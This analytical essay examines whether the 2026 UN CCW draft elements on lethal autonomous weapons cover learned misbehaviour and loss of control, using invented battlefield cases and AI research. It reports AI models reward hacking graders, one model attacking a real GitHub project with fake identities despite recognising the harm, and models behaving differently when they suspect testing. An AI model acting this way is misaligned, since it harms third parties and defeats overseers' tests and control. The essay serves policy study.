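# Predictability and reliability in the UN autonomous weapons talks: can the draft rules cover loss of control over AI?

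## The expert group, its text and three kinds of failure

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without a person operating them at that moment. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (the expert group) adopted a set of elements for a possible future instrument. The elements cover what counts as LAWS, which uses are prohibited, how much control people must keep, and who is accountable when something goes wrong.

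LAWS can contain learned systems, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from handwritten rules as in older software. A learned system can do something its makers and users never intended, even though nobody misused it and no part failed. The adopted elements could be read as covering such behaviour, since some of the rules concern a weapon's effects, whatever their cause. On the contrary reading, the elements cover only operator error and weapon malfunction, because they belong to the law of war, which deals with people attacking targets.

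Both sides can cite *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to UN delegates by the group's chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch. He said that the group leaves some topics to other forums because it has a "narrowly defined mandate". He also said that its members want to combat risks of AI and autonomy in weapons "that no State wants to become reality". He did not say whether a weapon escaping its owners' control is one of those risks or one of the topics left to other forums.

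### A treaty in parts, run by consensus

States drew up the CCW to deal with conventional weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or that strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in five annexed protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Protocol IV, for instance, prohibits lasers designed to blind. A state that joins the convention must accept at least two protocols of its choice, and each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. A binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons would most naturally be a sixth protocol.

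What the forum has going for it is its membership. In den Bosch counted 128 parties, including all the major military powers, and contrasted this with some other weapons treaties. (The United States, Russia and China all stand outside the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.)

The drawback is that the parties decide by consensus, without a vote. The chair puts a text to the room, and it passes unless at least one state objects, so silence counts as assent. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the announcement by the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, that 128 states had reached consensus. That figure is the treaty's whole membership, so it includes every state that did not block the text, and some of them were far from enthusiastic.

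The same rule works against large groups of willing states. By August 2026, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties (just over half of the membership), had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). The treaty's Review Conference that November still ended without a negotiating mandate. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

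Consensus also shapes the wording. A draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation can therefore withhold agreement on one paragraph until it gets its way on another, right up to the end of the talks. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had done more or less this. According to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that important paragraphs were deleted in the final week and that text developed over three years underwent late changes, some of them fundamental. Russia, which like Austria had joined the consensus a week earlier, welcomed the report at the same meeting and said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on these weapons.

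### From informal meetings to an adopted text

The parties to the CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016, the parties' Review Conference, held about every five years, replaced these meetings with a formal expert group open to every party. The group first met in 2017.

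Progress after that was uneven, as the chronology in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* shows. By 2018 the group had four options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, more discussion of how existing law applies, or nothing new, on the view that existing law suffices. In 2019 the parties endorsed a short list of guiding principles. The 2020 round lasted until April 2021 and produced no agreed substantive report. Later in 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its deliberations. The 2022 report was brief. The 2023 report was fuller and included the statement that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

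In November 2023 the parties gave the group the mandate that led to the present text. The group was to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", but "without prejudging its nature". In den Bosch called this a carefully crafted formula. States that want a treaty and states that oppose one could work on the same paragraphs, because nobody had to say whether the paragraphs were meant for a treaty.

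The group then had 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, in den Bosch, put forward a draft known as the rolling text during the second session of 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. He described it as his "best guess" at what a set of elements could look like.

On 4 September 2026, with the mandate about to expire, in den Bosch read into the record how the group understood its description of LAWS. Turkey's delegate then listed Turkey's conditions for joining consensus, including that the text creates no new legal obligations. After that, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting, in den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets a session continue past its deadline, and called the parties back for 7:30 that evening to finish and adopt the report.

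The adopted elements keep the five-part order of the drafts. The first part characterises LAWS, in paragraph 25. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the characterisation in full. Its core is a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. According to in den Bosch's presentation of the report to the parties, the second part affirms that the law of war applies to LAWS and sets out the related prohibitions and regulations. The third part requires human control and judgement and includes measures to put this into practice. One of these measures, paragraph 36(d), concerns changes to a weapon's mission parameters. The fourth part contains measures to reduce risk over the weapon's whole life cycle, from design to use, including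 legal reviews (paragraph 37) and a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. The fifth part covers responsibility and accountability.

### The law behind the text

All five parts rely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies equally to all sides, regardless of who started the war. The December 2025 draft names IHL's three main principles for attacks (distinction, proportionality and precautions) but does not define them, because the delegates all knew what they were. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty separate from the CCW's protocols, states them most fully. Some CCW parties, including Turkey, have not joined Additional Protocol I.

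Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Medical staff and vehicles also have special protection. Proportionality accepts that a lawful attack may harm civilians nearby, but forbids the attack if the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. People must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that they misidentified the target.

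The words "expects", "anticipated", "feasible" and "apparent" all refer to somebody's state of knowledge. Lawyers judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a terrible outcome does not by itself prove a violation. A commander who shells a building after honest and careful checks, and then learns that families were sheltering in the cellar, may have broken no rule.

Under the December 2025 draft, IHL "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Digital Watch lists nearly the same sentence among the points that the chair of the 2020 session thought ready for agreement. The sentence is meant to stop anyone from blaming the weapon, but it also means that the legal question is always what some person or state did, knew or neglected, whatever the weapon does. The contrary reading rests mainly on this. If a machine-learning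 system does harm that no person intended or could reasonably have foreseen, law that binds only people and states may barely apply.

IHL also contains rules about weapons themselves. It prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, however carefully a soldier uses them. The group's drafts build on this by prohibiting some LAWS outright and regulating the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach.

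### An invented case

What follows is invented. It describes no actual weapon or incident.

An army owns a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. A learned system, the target recogniser, decides from camera images whether a vehicle below is a mobile air-defence radar. The developers trained it on many thousands of pictures in which the radar vehicles had a tall mast and the trucks, buses and tanks used as counter-examples did not. The recogniser learned to rely on the mast, which identified the radars in those pictures and was easier to pick up than the shape of the antenna. The developers did not intend this or notice it. When they tested the recogniser on new pictures from the same sources, it passed with a high score because a mast still indicated a radar.

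A commander has good intelligence that enemy radars are operating in a valley. She orders the munition to search a fixed area there for two hours and to attack only air-defence radars. Her information shows no civilians in the area. She has read the manual and the test results, and she stays within the limits they set. Forty minutes into the flight, a convoy of ambulances drives into the valley. Each carries a tall radio mast because telephone coverage is poor. The munition dives into the first ambulance. Two more munitions from the same batch, already in the air, attack the second and third.

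Afterwards the investigators find nothing broken. The cameras worked, the airframe flew where it should, and the software on board was identical to the version that had passed the tests.

Applying the three principles gives an uncomfortable result, because ambulances were attacked and yet it is hard to find much that the commander did wrong. Attacking ambulances is a plain breach of distinction, but no person directed an attack at them. The commander weighed the civilian harm she expected, which was none, against a real military advantage. She took the precautions open to her before launch. The duty to call off an attack depends on the error becoming apparent to someone, which didn't happen until the first explosion. A strict lawyer might still fault her for sending an autonomous weapon where unexpected vehicles could turn up.

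### Operator error, malfunction and learned misbehaviour

Small changes to the story produce different kinds of failure. Suppose the commander's staff had typed in the wrong coordinates, and the munition had searched the next valley, where the manual warned against using it. That would be operator error, in which a person's mistake in using a system that works as intended leads to harm. If the satellite receiver had instead failed and the munition had drifted out of its area, that would be a malfunction, in which hardware or software departs from its specification.

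In the first version of the story, no component was broken and the operator was not at fault. Training produced harmful behaviour that no one intended, referred to here as learned misbehaviour. Researchers have produced shortcuts of this kind in experiments with far less dangerous systems.

The line between malfunction and learned misbehaviour depends partly on how the buyer wrote the contract, which is a problem for a legal category. An engineer could call it a malfunction when a radar recogniser picks out ambulances, because the recogniser is not doing its job. That is right if the specification is "attack only air-defence radars", since the munition departed from it. But if the specification is "identify radars correctly in at least 97 per cent of test images", the munition met it. Engineers write specifications of the second sort because they can check them. The first sort is closer to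 what everybody wants, but no test on a finite set of pictures can establish that a munition meets it.

The opposite objection is that this is human error at an earlier stage, because the manufacturer should have included vehicles with masts among the counter-examples. Sometimes this will be fair. If the army's own files held photographs of ambulances with masts and nobody looked, that is negligence, which the law already covers. But the mast is obvious only in hindsight. The recogniser could have learned to rely on tyre tracks, paint colour or the season in which the photographs were taken, and a careful team could rule out a hundred such cues and miss the one that mattered. In the strict sense, learned misbehaviour includes only failures that occur even though the people involved took reasonable care. Nobody knows how many such failures there are, and the number will shrink as the standard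 of reasonable care rises.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training, clear instructions and better screens help against operator error. Inspection, maintenance and backup parts help against malfunction. None of these would have saved the ambulances. An army's self-interest also helps less than it might seem to. "No military has an interest in unpredictable and unreliable weapon systems," in den Bosch told the delegates in 2025. That is surely true, but the army in the story had test results that gave it every reason to believe its munition was predictable and reliable.

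### Loss of control, mild and strong

Loss of control here means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, limit or stop what it does. Learned misbehaviour can cause it, but either can occur without the other. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone that is working as intended, its owners lose control of it even though its training was not at fault. If a recogniser selects an ambulance as a target, but an officer watching the picture presses the abort button in time, the system has misbehaved but is still under control.

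The International AI Safety Report, a scientific survey backed by some thirty governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control more narrowly. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, reserved the term for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The munition does not meet that definition, because it is a narrow system and would have run out of fuel within hours.

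Loss of control has a mild form and a strong one. In the mild form, a weapon attacks the wrong thing and nobody can prevent it in time, but the damage has limits that people set in advance, such as an area, a number of hours or a single warhead. In the strong form, the system acts against the people who are supposed to control it, or they cannot stop it at all. Most of the public worry about AI and extinction concerns the strong form, while most of what an arms-control text can plausibly say about a munition concerns the mild one. The two forms shade into each other, although it is reasonable to object that the mild one should not be called loss of control. All three munitions over the valley carried the same recogniser and therefore the same fault. If an army launched three thousand of them, over a wider area and for longer, the failure could no longer be described as one weapon attacking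 the wrong thing.

Another invented version of the story is closer to the strong form. The learned system is a mission planner that chooses routes, timing and the moment of attack for a long-range drone. The developers trained it by trial and error in simulation, where it scored points for each target destroyed. Recall orders were rare in the simulator and usually arrived when the target was already out of reach, so turning back lost the planner no points. In the field, headquarters learns that the enemy unit has surrendered and sends a recall when the drone is minutes away and has a clear path to the target. The on-board log shows that the message arrived, but the planner continues the mission and the drone attacks.

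Once again, nothing is broken and nobody on the ground has made a mistake. In training, obeying a recall never conflicted with reaching a target, so what the planner would do when the two did conflict was left to chance. The failure requires no malice in the machine, or even a wish to disobey. That makes no practical difference to the people at headquarters. They gave a lawful order to stop, and the weapon received it but did not stop. How serious this is depends mostly on whether a separate circuit can cut the engine whatever the planner computes. If it can, headquarters still has control, and the incident is an alarming near miss. If the recall order reaches the engine only through the planner, headquarters has no control until the fuel runs out.

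## How learned systems misbehave without breaking down

The developers of a learned system define a score and use an algorithm to find behaviour that scores well. For an image recogniser, the score might be the share of training pictures it labels correctly. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is a running total of rewards. In both cases, the score is a proxy for something the developers want but cannot measure directly.

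At each step of training, the system produces an output, and the algorithm scores it and slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers (there may be billions) in the direction that would have scored better. After many steps, the system follows some rule that earned high scores on the training cases. Usually many rules would have done so, including the one the developers intended. Another may rely on a misleading cue, like the masts on the radar vehicles in the invented valley. As long as the cue accompanies every success, both rules earn the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer the intended one.

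A learned system may follow a rule based on a cue that went with success in training. When conditions change and the cue no longer predicts success, the system goes on applying its rule as skilfully as before. In specification gaming, the score leaves out something the designers wanted, and the system exploits the gap. In goal misgeneralisation, the score can be faultless, but the system has learned a different goal that happened to fit the training cases. In brittle perception, the system misreads its surroundings. The boundaries between these failures are blurry, but a better score would fix only specification gaming.

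### Specification gaming

A system games its specification when it meets its objective as written in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. In a classic example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

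Current language models do this in more sophisticated ways. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of AI evaluations, describes two cases involving Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. Asked to make a training program run faster, the model moved the computation into a function outside the part being timed, so the timing covered little more than a lookup. Asked to build a forecasting model, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Unlike the boat, which stumbled on its lagoon, Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the grading set-up itself.

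The best-known military example is a simulated test that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described it in 2023 at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. As PolitiFact recounts, he said a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go-ahead. In his account, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it responded to a "no-go" by attacking its operator. After further training not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

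The story spread widely, and on 2 June the society added a correction to its website. According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, Hamilton admitted misspeaking and said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton added. The defence news site TWZ updated its own report with the correction, but the original version still circulates.

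The drone story illustrates specification gaming well, since a veto loses the drone points and removing the veto wins them back, but it has no value as evidence. For a drone to learn this by trial and error, someone would have had to build a simulator that included an operator, allowed the drone to hit that operator, and kept awarding points afterwards. A system that already had broad knowledge of the world might not need a simulator to arrive at the idea, which is a reason to look at language models separately.

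### Goal misgeneralisation

The hypothetical drone planner that kept flying after it was recalled had a faulty score, because its developers awarded points for destroying targets and none for obeying recalls. Suppose they had corrected the score by adding a heavy penalty for ignoring a recall, but every recall in the simulator came when the target was already out of reach. In the simulator, a planner that turns back because it was recalled would behave exactly like one that turns back because it can no longer reach the target. Neither would ever incur the penalty, so training could produce either one.

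*CoinRun* (2023) formally defines goal misgeneralisation. Let R be the true reward and R′ some other reward. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the system behaves as a maximiser of R′ both in training and in new conditions, but a maximiser of R would behave the same way only in training. For the planner, R is "destroy targets unless recalled" and R′ is "destroy any target within reach". *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that the system must be able to pursue the intended goal in the new conditions. The planner meets this requirement because it can fly home.

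*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported early demonstrations in simple video games. In one game, the agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent dodged obstacles as well as before but still generally ran to the end of the level. In another game, the agent had to open boxes with keys. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), when conditions changed, the agent competently collected many keys, although most were no longer useful for opening boxes.

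These are toy worlds, and the experimenters deliberately arranged the misleading cues. The demonstrations show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in a system whose developers were trying to avoid it. Researchers have also made progress on remedies. For the coin game, *CoinRun* describes an agent that learns several reward hypotheses that fit its training instead of committing to one. This helps if the right hypothesis is among them and the agent has a way to choose it.

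When a learned weapon system pursues the wrong goal, the usual response to poor performance, improving the system's capabilities, can make the failure worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* gives the example of a system that plans with an internal model of the world. A better world model helps if the system fails because it predicts badly, but if it has the wrong goal, the better model helps it reach that goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

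### Brittle perception

The radar recogniser that picked out ambulances doesn't fit that definition well. It had never learned what a radar antenna looks like, so it couldn't do the intended job in the valley. It misclassified what the camera showed, and the munition acted on that classification.

Medical imaging provides an unusually clear real case. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on X-rays from two American institutions. On new X-rays from the same two institutions, their best network scored 0.931 on a standard measure, the probability that it ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia. On X-rays from a third institution the figure was 0.815. (Guessing gives 0.5.)

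Zech and colleagues also found a likely reason. A network could identify which institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and about a third of the X-rays at one institution showed pneumonia, against roughly one in eighty at the other. A network could therefore predict pneumonia well from the institution alone. That shortcut was useless at the third institution. The equipment worked, and the network would have scored highly on a test using images from the original institutions.

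A battlefield is harder for a recogniser than a third hospital. Weather, dust and damage change how vehicles look. The other side also has every reason to find out what the recogniser relies on and to imitate it or hide it, a problem hospitals do not usually face.

### The July 2026 test

Most of the recent evidence concerns language-model agents, a different sort of system. An agent of this kind is trained largely on text and works through a long task by itself, running programs and using websites. The most detailed case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models.

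In July 2026 UK AISI tested how well such agents could hack by asking them to extract a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

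Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's reconstruction of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route into the network. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed a machine on the test network contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and tried to plant malware in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project's human developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through an anonymity network, submitted a malicious change and emailed the maintainers while posing as a person. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 created a second false identity to vouch for it. The maintainers never accepted the change, and the run ended only because the model reached its text limit. AISI found no resulting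 real-world harm.

Mythos 5's behaviour looks like learned misbehaviour, because nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, although AISI acknowledges that its own choices partly enabled it. The model did not break out of its test environment, since AISI had deliberately provided the internet connection. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that ten Mythos 5 runs had flawed instructions, and that in seven of them the model tried to attack the prohibited route. A sceptic can fairly call the flawed instructions operator error. But AISI says that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Those runs are better evidence of learned misbehaviour, although the internet was still open and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

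### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic both re-examined the incident to find out what would have stopped it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's experiments. On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's record of its work into a summary, from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the internet's responses. They ran this 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to 16. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

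With about four statements of fact added, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements added. The rate fell only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 then continued the attack in three of 25 runs, which is still a poor result for a direct prohibition.

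Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic restarted the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, but in only 13 per cent after Anthropic had edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that real people might come to harm. From the middle of the attack onwards, the model stopped of its own accord in just 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum". Timing seems to explain most of the difference between the early replays and AISI's results, because AISI made its additions when the attack was already under way.

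Järviniemi and colleagues have a related hypothesis, which they call motivated reasoning. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons. In 90 per cent of its answers it cited as evidence the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. All the invalid reasons the researchers catalogued favoured carrying on. Such statements may not accurately reflect what goes on inside a model, but random error does not easily explain why they all favoured the same conclusion. The researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task. Without more information about the training, they could not confirm this, and an outsider cannot tell whether the score used in training was wrong or the model generalised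 badly from a good one.

To see whether the incident was a fluke, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting but forbidden third party to attack. Of the eight models that AISI tested, six attempted at least once to deliver malicious code to the third party, at very different rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
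| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The rates vary too much between models to support a general claim that language models do this, but the variation is less reassuring than it looks. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, not harm or the rules. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, so AISI cannot tell whether they had improved or were behaving well only because of that suspicion. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also difficult to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs the model stated, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated.

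These findings support only limited conclusions, because the original incident involved a single evaluation with unusual permissions and some faulty instructions, and the follow-up experiments took place in simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they have no evidence on how far the findings extend beyond cybersecurity. The 60 per cent rate applies only to Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises. There is stronger evidence that the behaviour exists, because it has also appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes earlier incidents in the company's own cyber tests partly to lapses in operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

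### From language models to weapons

None of these experiments involved a weapon, but armed forces are acquiring both kinds of technology. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which use a camera and onboard software to keep a drone on its target when jamming cuts the pilot's link. The same month, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for uses including AI agents in several mission areas. Neither announcement described a language model choosing whom to attack.

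How much of this evidence applies to a weapon depends on which part of the weapon was trained. For a target recogniser, the X-ray study is a far better guide than Mythos 5. A military recogniser may well be a neural network of the same general type as the one in that study, similarly trained on labelled images, and it can fail for the same reason. It outputs only labels and positions, so it cannot open an email account or argue with a maintainer, and results about motivated reasoning barely apply to it.

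The boat and the coin are the examples most similar to a planner trained in simulation. The same kind of failure can occur in such a planner, because it requires only that the training cases fail to distinguish the intended goal from another one. How often it would occur can't be inferred from these examples, because that depends on how closely the simulator resembles the field and on whether the developers thought to include cases such as a recall that arrives while the target is still within reach.

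The AISI findings are most relevant to a language model that plans or coordinates attacks, for instance by assigning targets to a group of drones and revising the plan as reports come in. Such a model would have a task to finish and would receive evidence that some of its targets were not what they seemed. If it treated reports of civilians the way Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer was real, more information from the field would not help much. There are good reasons to doubt this extrapolation, since an army would presumably allow the model far fewer actions than AISI did, keep its filters on, and choose a model with a better record than Mythos 5.

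## Which systems the text covers

Paragraph 25, which characterises LAWS, is the first test of whether the adopted elements apply to a faulty target recogniser or to a language model that assigns targets to drones. The later prohibitions and safeguards apply only to LAWS, so they do not cover a system outside paragraph 25, however badly it behaves. International humanitarian law still governs the use of such a system. France's delegate made this point on 31 August 2026, the first day of the final week, saying that leaving a system out of the characterisation creates no legal void, according to the automatic transcript of the afternoon session from the United Nations (2026).

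Paragraph 25 only sets the scope. As Pakistan's delegate stressed, it does not prohibit anything, but delegations still fought over nearly every word. Those who wanted it narrow often worried that it would cover missiles, torpedoes and mines that armies have used for decades. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, called the draft paragraph workable and warned against reducing its scope. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), lists the characterisation among the positive elements of a final report that it thinks Russia, the United States and others weakened.

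### From the December draft to the adopted wording

The main sentence of paragraph 25 has four parts. The table compares the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS with the adopted wording as quoted on EJIL: Talk!

| Part | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up | "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
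| Functions | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| Loss of life | not in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human role | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The word "identify" was missing from the draft in September 2025, and some states wanted it back. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that some delegates took it to mean drawing up a profile of what counts as a target, while others took it to mean recognising an object in the field that matches a profile. The ICRC warned that, under the first meaning, a weapon that cannot draw up its own target profile would not count as LAWS, and many cannot. The chair, in den Bosch, later treated a system that picks objects out of a category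 given to it by people as LAWS, which fits the second meaning.

With a learned recogniser, the two meanings overlap. Its developers name the category, "air-defence radar", but training determines which features count, and in the invented valley the feature was a tall mast. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning session of 31 August, the American delegate said that the people programming a weapon set the criteria it uses to decide whether to engage. That describes handwritten software well, but nobody had set the mast as a criterion. The munition is LAWS on either meaning, since it matched objects to a profile and its training had, in effect, produced that profile.

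The reference to loss of life came out of a dispute more than a decade old. According to Varella, China, India, Russia, the United States and several others insisted on the word "lethal" because it is in the group's mandate. Their opponents replied that IHL does not classify weapons by lethality, and that weapons which maim people or wreck buildings matter too. In the last week, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, offered the phrase "with lethal force". Panama's delegate asked whether the text would then exclude a weapon that cost a civilian a limb.

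The adopted phrase covers more than its even narrower wording suggests. Under paragraph 25(b), a system still meets the characterisation when a particular use of it only injures people or damages objects. The main sentence requires only that the system be capable of killing. Pakistan had pointed out that otherwise nobody could tell whether a system was LAWS until after it had fired. A munition meant to hit radars therefore qualifies, because its warhead could kill people nearby.

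The change to the human role is mostly editorial. Under both versions, a programmer's advance work does not count as intervention. Neither version specifies how much a person must do during the attack to count as intervening.

### Ability and purpose

On 31 August, China proposed limiting the paragraph to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons", so that coverage would depend on the makers' purpose. Its delegate worried that a device for lighting up or marking a battlefield could hit someone in extreme circumstances and so count as LAWS. According to United Nations records, In den Bosch answered that armies often end up using weapons for purposes they weren't designed for, and cited the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved effective against tanks.

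The CCW already has a purpose test in Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to objects or burn people. Many lawyers conclude that the protocol leaves out white phosphorus shells made for smoke screens, although white phosphorus burns people severely. India preferred "designed to" and distinguished it from "primarily designed".

In den Bosch, who chaired the talks, said on 4 September that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the group had considered tests based on design purpose or primary function and had not adopted them: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." Only Turkey's delegate spoke afterwards. She did not dispute this reading, but she called the characterisation descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The chair's statement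 is not part of paragraph 25, but it agrees with the paragraph's plain wording.

This is an improvement for learned systems, because training can produce abilities that nobody intended, and a test based on purpose would miss them. Suppose a company builds a drone whose learned planner finds targets and is designed to wait for an officer's approval before every strike, but the planner's software can also send the release command directly. Under China's wording, the drone's owner could argue that it was never designed to kill without human intervention and is therefore not LAWS. Under the adopted wording it is LAWS, because it could fire without approval, even if it never has.

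It is hard to find out whether a system could do this. Nobody can yet work out a large neural network's abilities by inspecting it, the way an engineer can tell from drawings how far a gun barrel elevates, so testers mostly have to run trials. If a planner never fires unprompted in a thousand trials, it may lack the ability, or the trials may not have included the conditions that bring it out. A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as INHR, a non-governmental organisation that runs expert dialogues on military AI, told delegates on 31 August. The same possibility cast doubt on AISI's results for the newer Anthropic models. A state could therefore conclude in good faith that its drone falls outside paragraph 25, and learn that it was wrong when the drone first carries out an unintended engagement.

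Hardware can settle some of these cases. If the release circuit stays open until an officer closes a physical switch, the drone cannot fire unprompted, whatever the planner has learned. If only software prevents the planner from firing the weapon, applying the capability test requires predicting how that software will behave.

The wording also leaves open how much modification to allow for. A competent engineer could turn a hobby drone into a crude autonomous weapon in days, but the definition can't reasonably cover every hobby drone. The present tense of "is capable" suggests judging the system as it stands. A weapon with an automatic mode that its owner has switched off is harder to classify, though the chair's statement seems to count it as LAWS.

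### When people have chosen the target

Under the first sentence of paragraph 25(a), a system can still fit the characterisation of LAWS when a human being has determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence excludes a system when the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Without an exception like this, an ordinary missile fired at a chosen ship might count as LAWS.

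The ICRC feared that "group" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general. Pakistan's delegate noted that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics, in which case the second sentence would cancel the first. The delegate said the text must still cover, for example, a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and for a long time, and that chooses its own engagements.

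Norway gave examples the next day (United Nations, 2026, transcript of 1 September). An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group because its members are together in space and time, even if nobody has singled out each tank. Three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield are neither, so a system sent after them would still be LAWS. In den Bosch similarly said in a statement on 4 September that a specific group is one the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it determines which objects within that category to engage, the system is LAWS.

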